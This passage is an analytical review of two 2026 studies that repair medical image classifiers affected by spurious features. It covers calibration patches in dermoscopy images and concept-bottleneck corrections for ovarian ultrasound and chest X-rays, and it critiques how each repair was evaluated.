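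*S²COPE* (2026) used 29,967 skin images in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to harmless lesions. Its concept-discovery system produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture" without any prior information about the patches. The researchers used these concepts to remove affected images from the training data, then retrained the classifier. The classifier used a frozen vision-language model, so this was not a repair of a CNN, but removing affected images could work for a CNN too.

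To measure the effect, they inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly. The patch caused a wrong answer in 74.9% of cases before the repair and 59.9% afterwards. This is an improvement, but a coloured sticker could still make the classifier miss most of the cancers it would otherwise have found.

Incomplete filtering may be part of the explanation. The filter found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it selected had one. For every 1,000 images with patches, it would miss 166 and also remove about 39 images without patches. The classifier could still learn from the missed images to associate patches with harmless lesions. The frozen model may also represent the patches so strongly that retraining a classifier on top of it can't fully solve the problem.

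In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) changed the concepts instead of the images. They translated the features of existing medical networks into the space of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They then built a concept bottleneck model to make the diagnosis, using 34 concepts for ultrasound images of the ovaries, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen, and 10 for chest X-rays.

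When this classifier made a mistake, an algorithm searched for the smallest change in the concepts that would correct the mistake. It ranked the concepts by how strongly the score for the right class responded to them. It then tried setting the first concept to 0 or 1, then all combinations for the first two, and so on until the answer was right or the search reached its limit. Thapa and colleagues added the corrected concept values to the training data for the last layer and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows the accuracy at each stage.

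| Test images | Original network | Concept classifier before repair | Concept classifier after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian ultrasound, similar to the training images | 89.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ovarian ultrasound, different from the training images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 53.7% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

For the chest X-rays, the first column refers to a simple classifier trained on the original network's features.

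The repair produced gains of 1.3 and 2 percentage points on two of the tests and made no difference on the other. The second group of ultrasound images contains 644, so the gain there is about eight more correct diagnoses. On the first group, the original network was still 4 points more accurate than the repaired classifier. On the chest X-rays, the classifier became better at ranking images by the likelihood of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, but slightly worse at ranking them by the likelihood of oedema.

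The search alone can't separate causes from spurious correlations, although Thapa and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. It looks for any concept values that produce the right answer, whether or not they are true of the image. Suppose the classifier misses a tumour in a scan that shows no fluid in the abdomen. Setting "fluid" to 1 might correct the diagnosis, but it would add a false statement about the scan to the training data. The researchers asked clinical experts to evaluate concept predictions and changes for the ultrasound images, which is a necessary check.

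A useful control would be to retrain the last layer with the same number of randomly chosen concept changes that also correct the answer. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would come from extra training on difficult cases rather than from a correct diagnosis.

Accuracy on ordinary test images can also be a misleading measure of a repair. If the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, they probably contain the same artefacts. A network that learns to ignore calibration patches then loses a cue that often led to the right answer, and its accuracy may fall even though the repair worked. *S²COPE* avoids this by inserting patches where they mislead the classifier, while Thapa and colleagues include ultrasound images that differ from the training data. A convincing evaluation would use both ordinary images, to measure any loss of accuracy, and misleading ones,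 to check whether the network still depends on the artefact.
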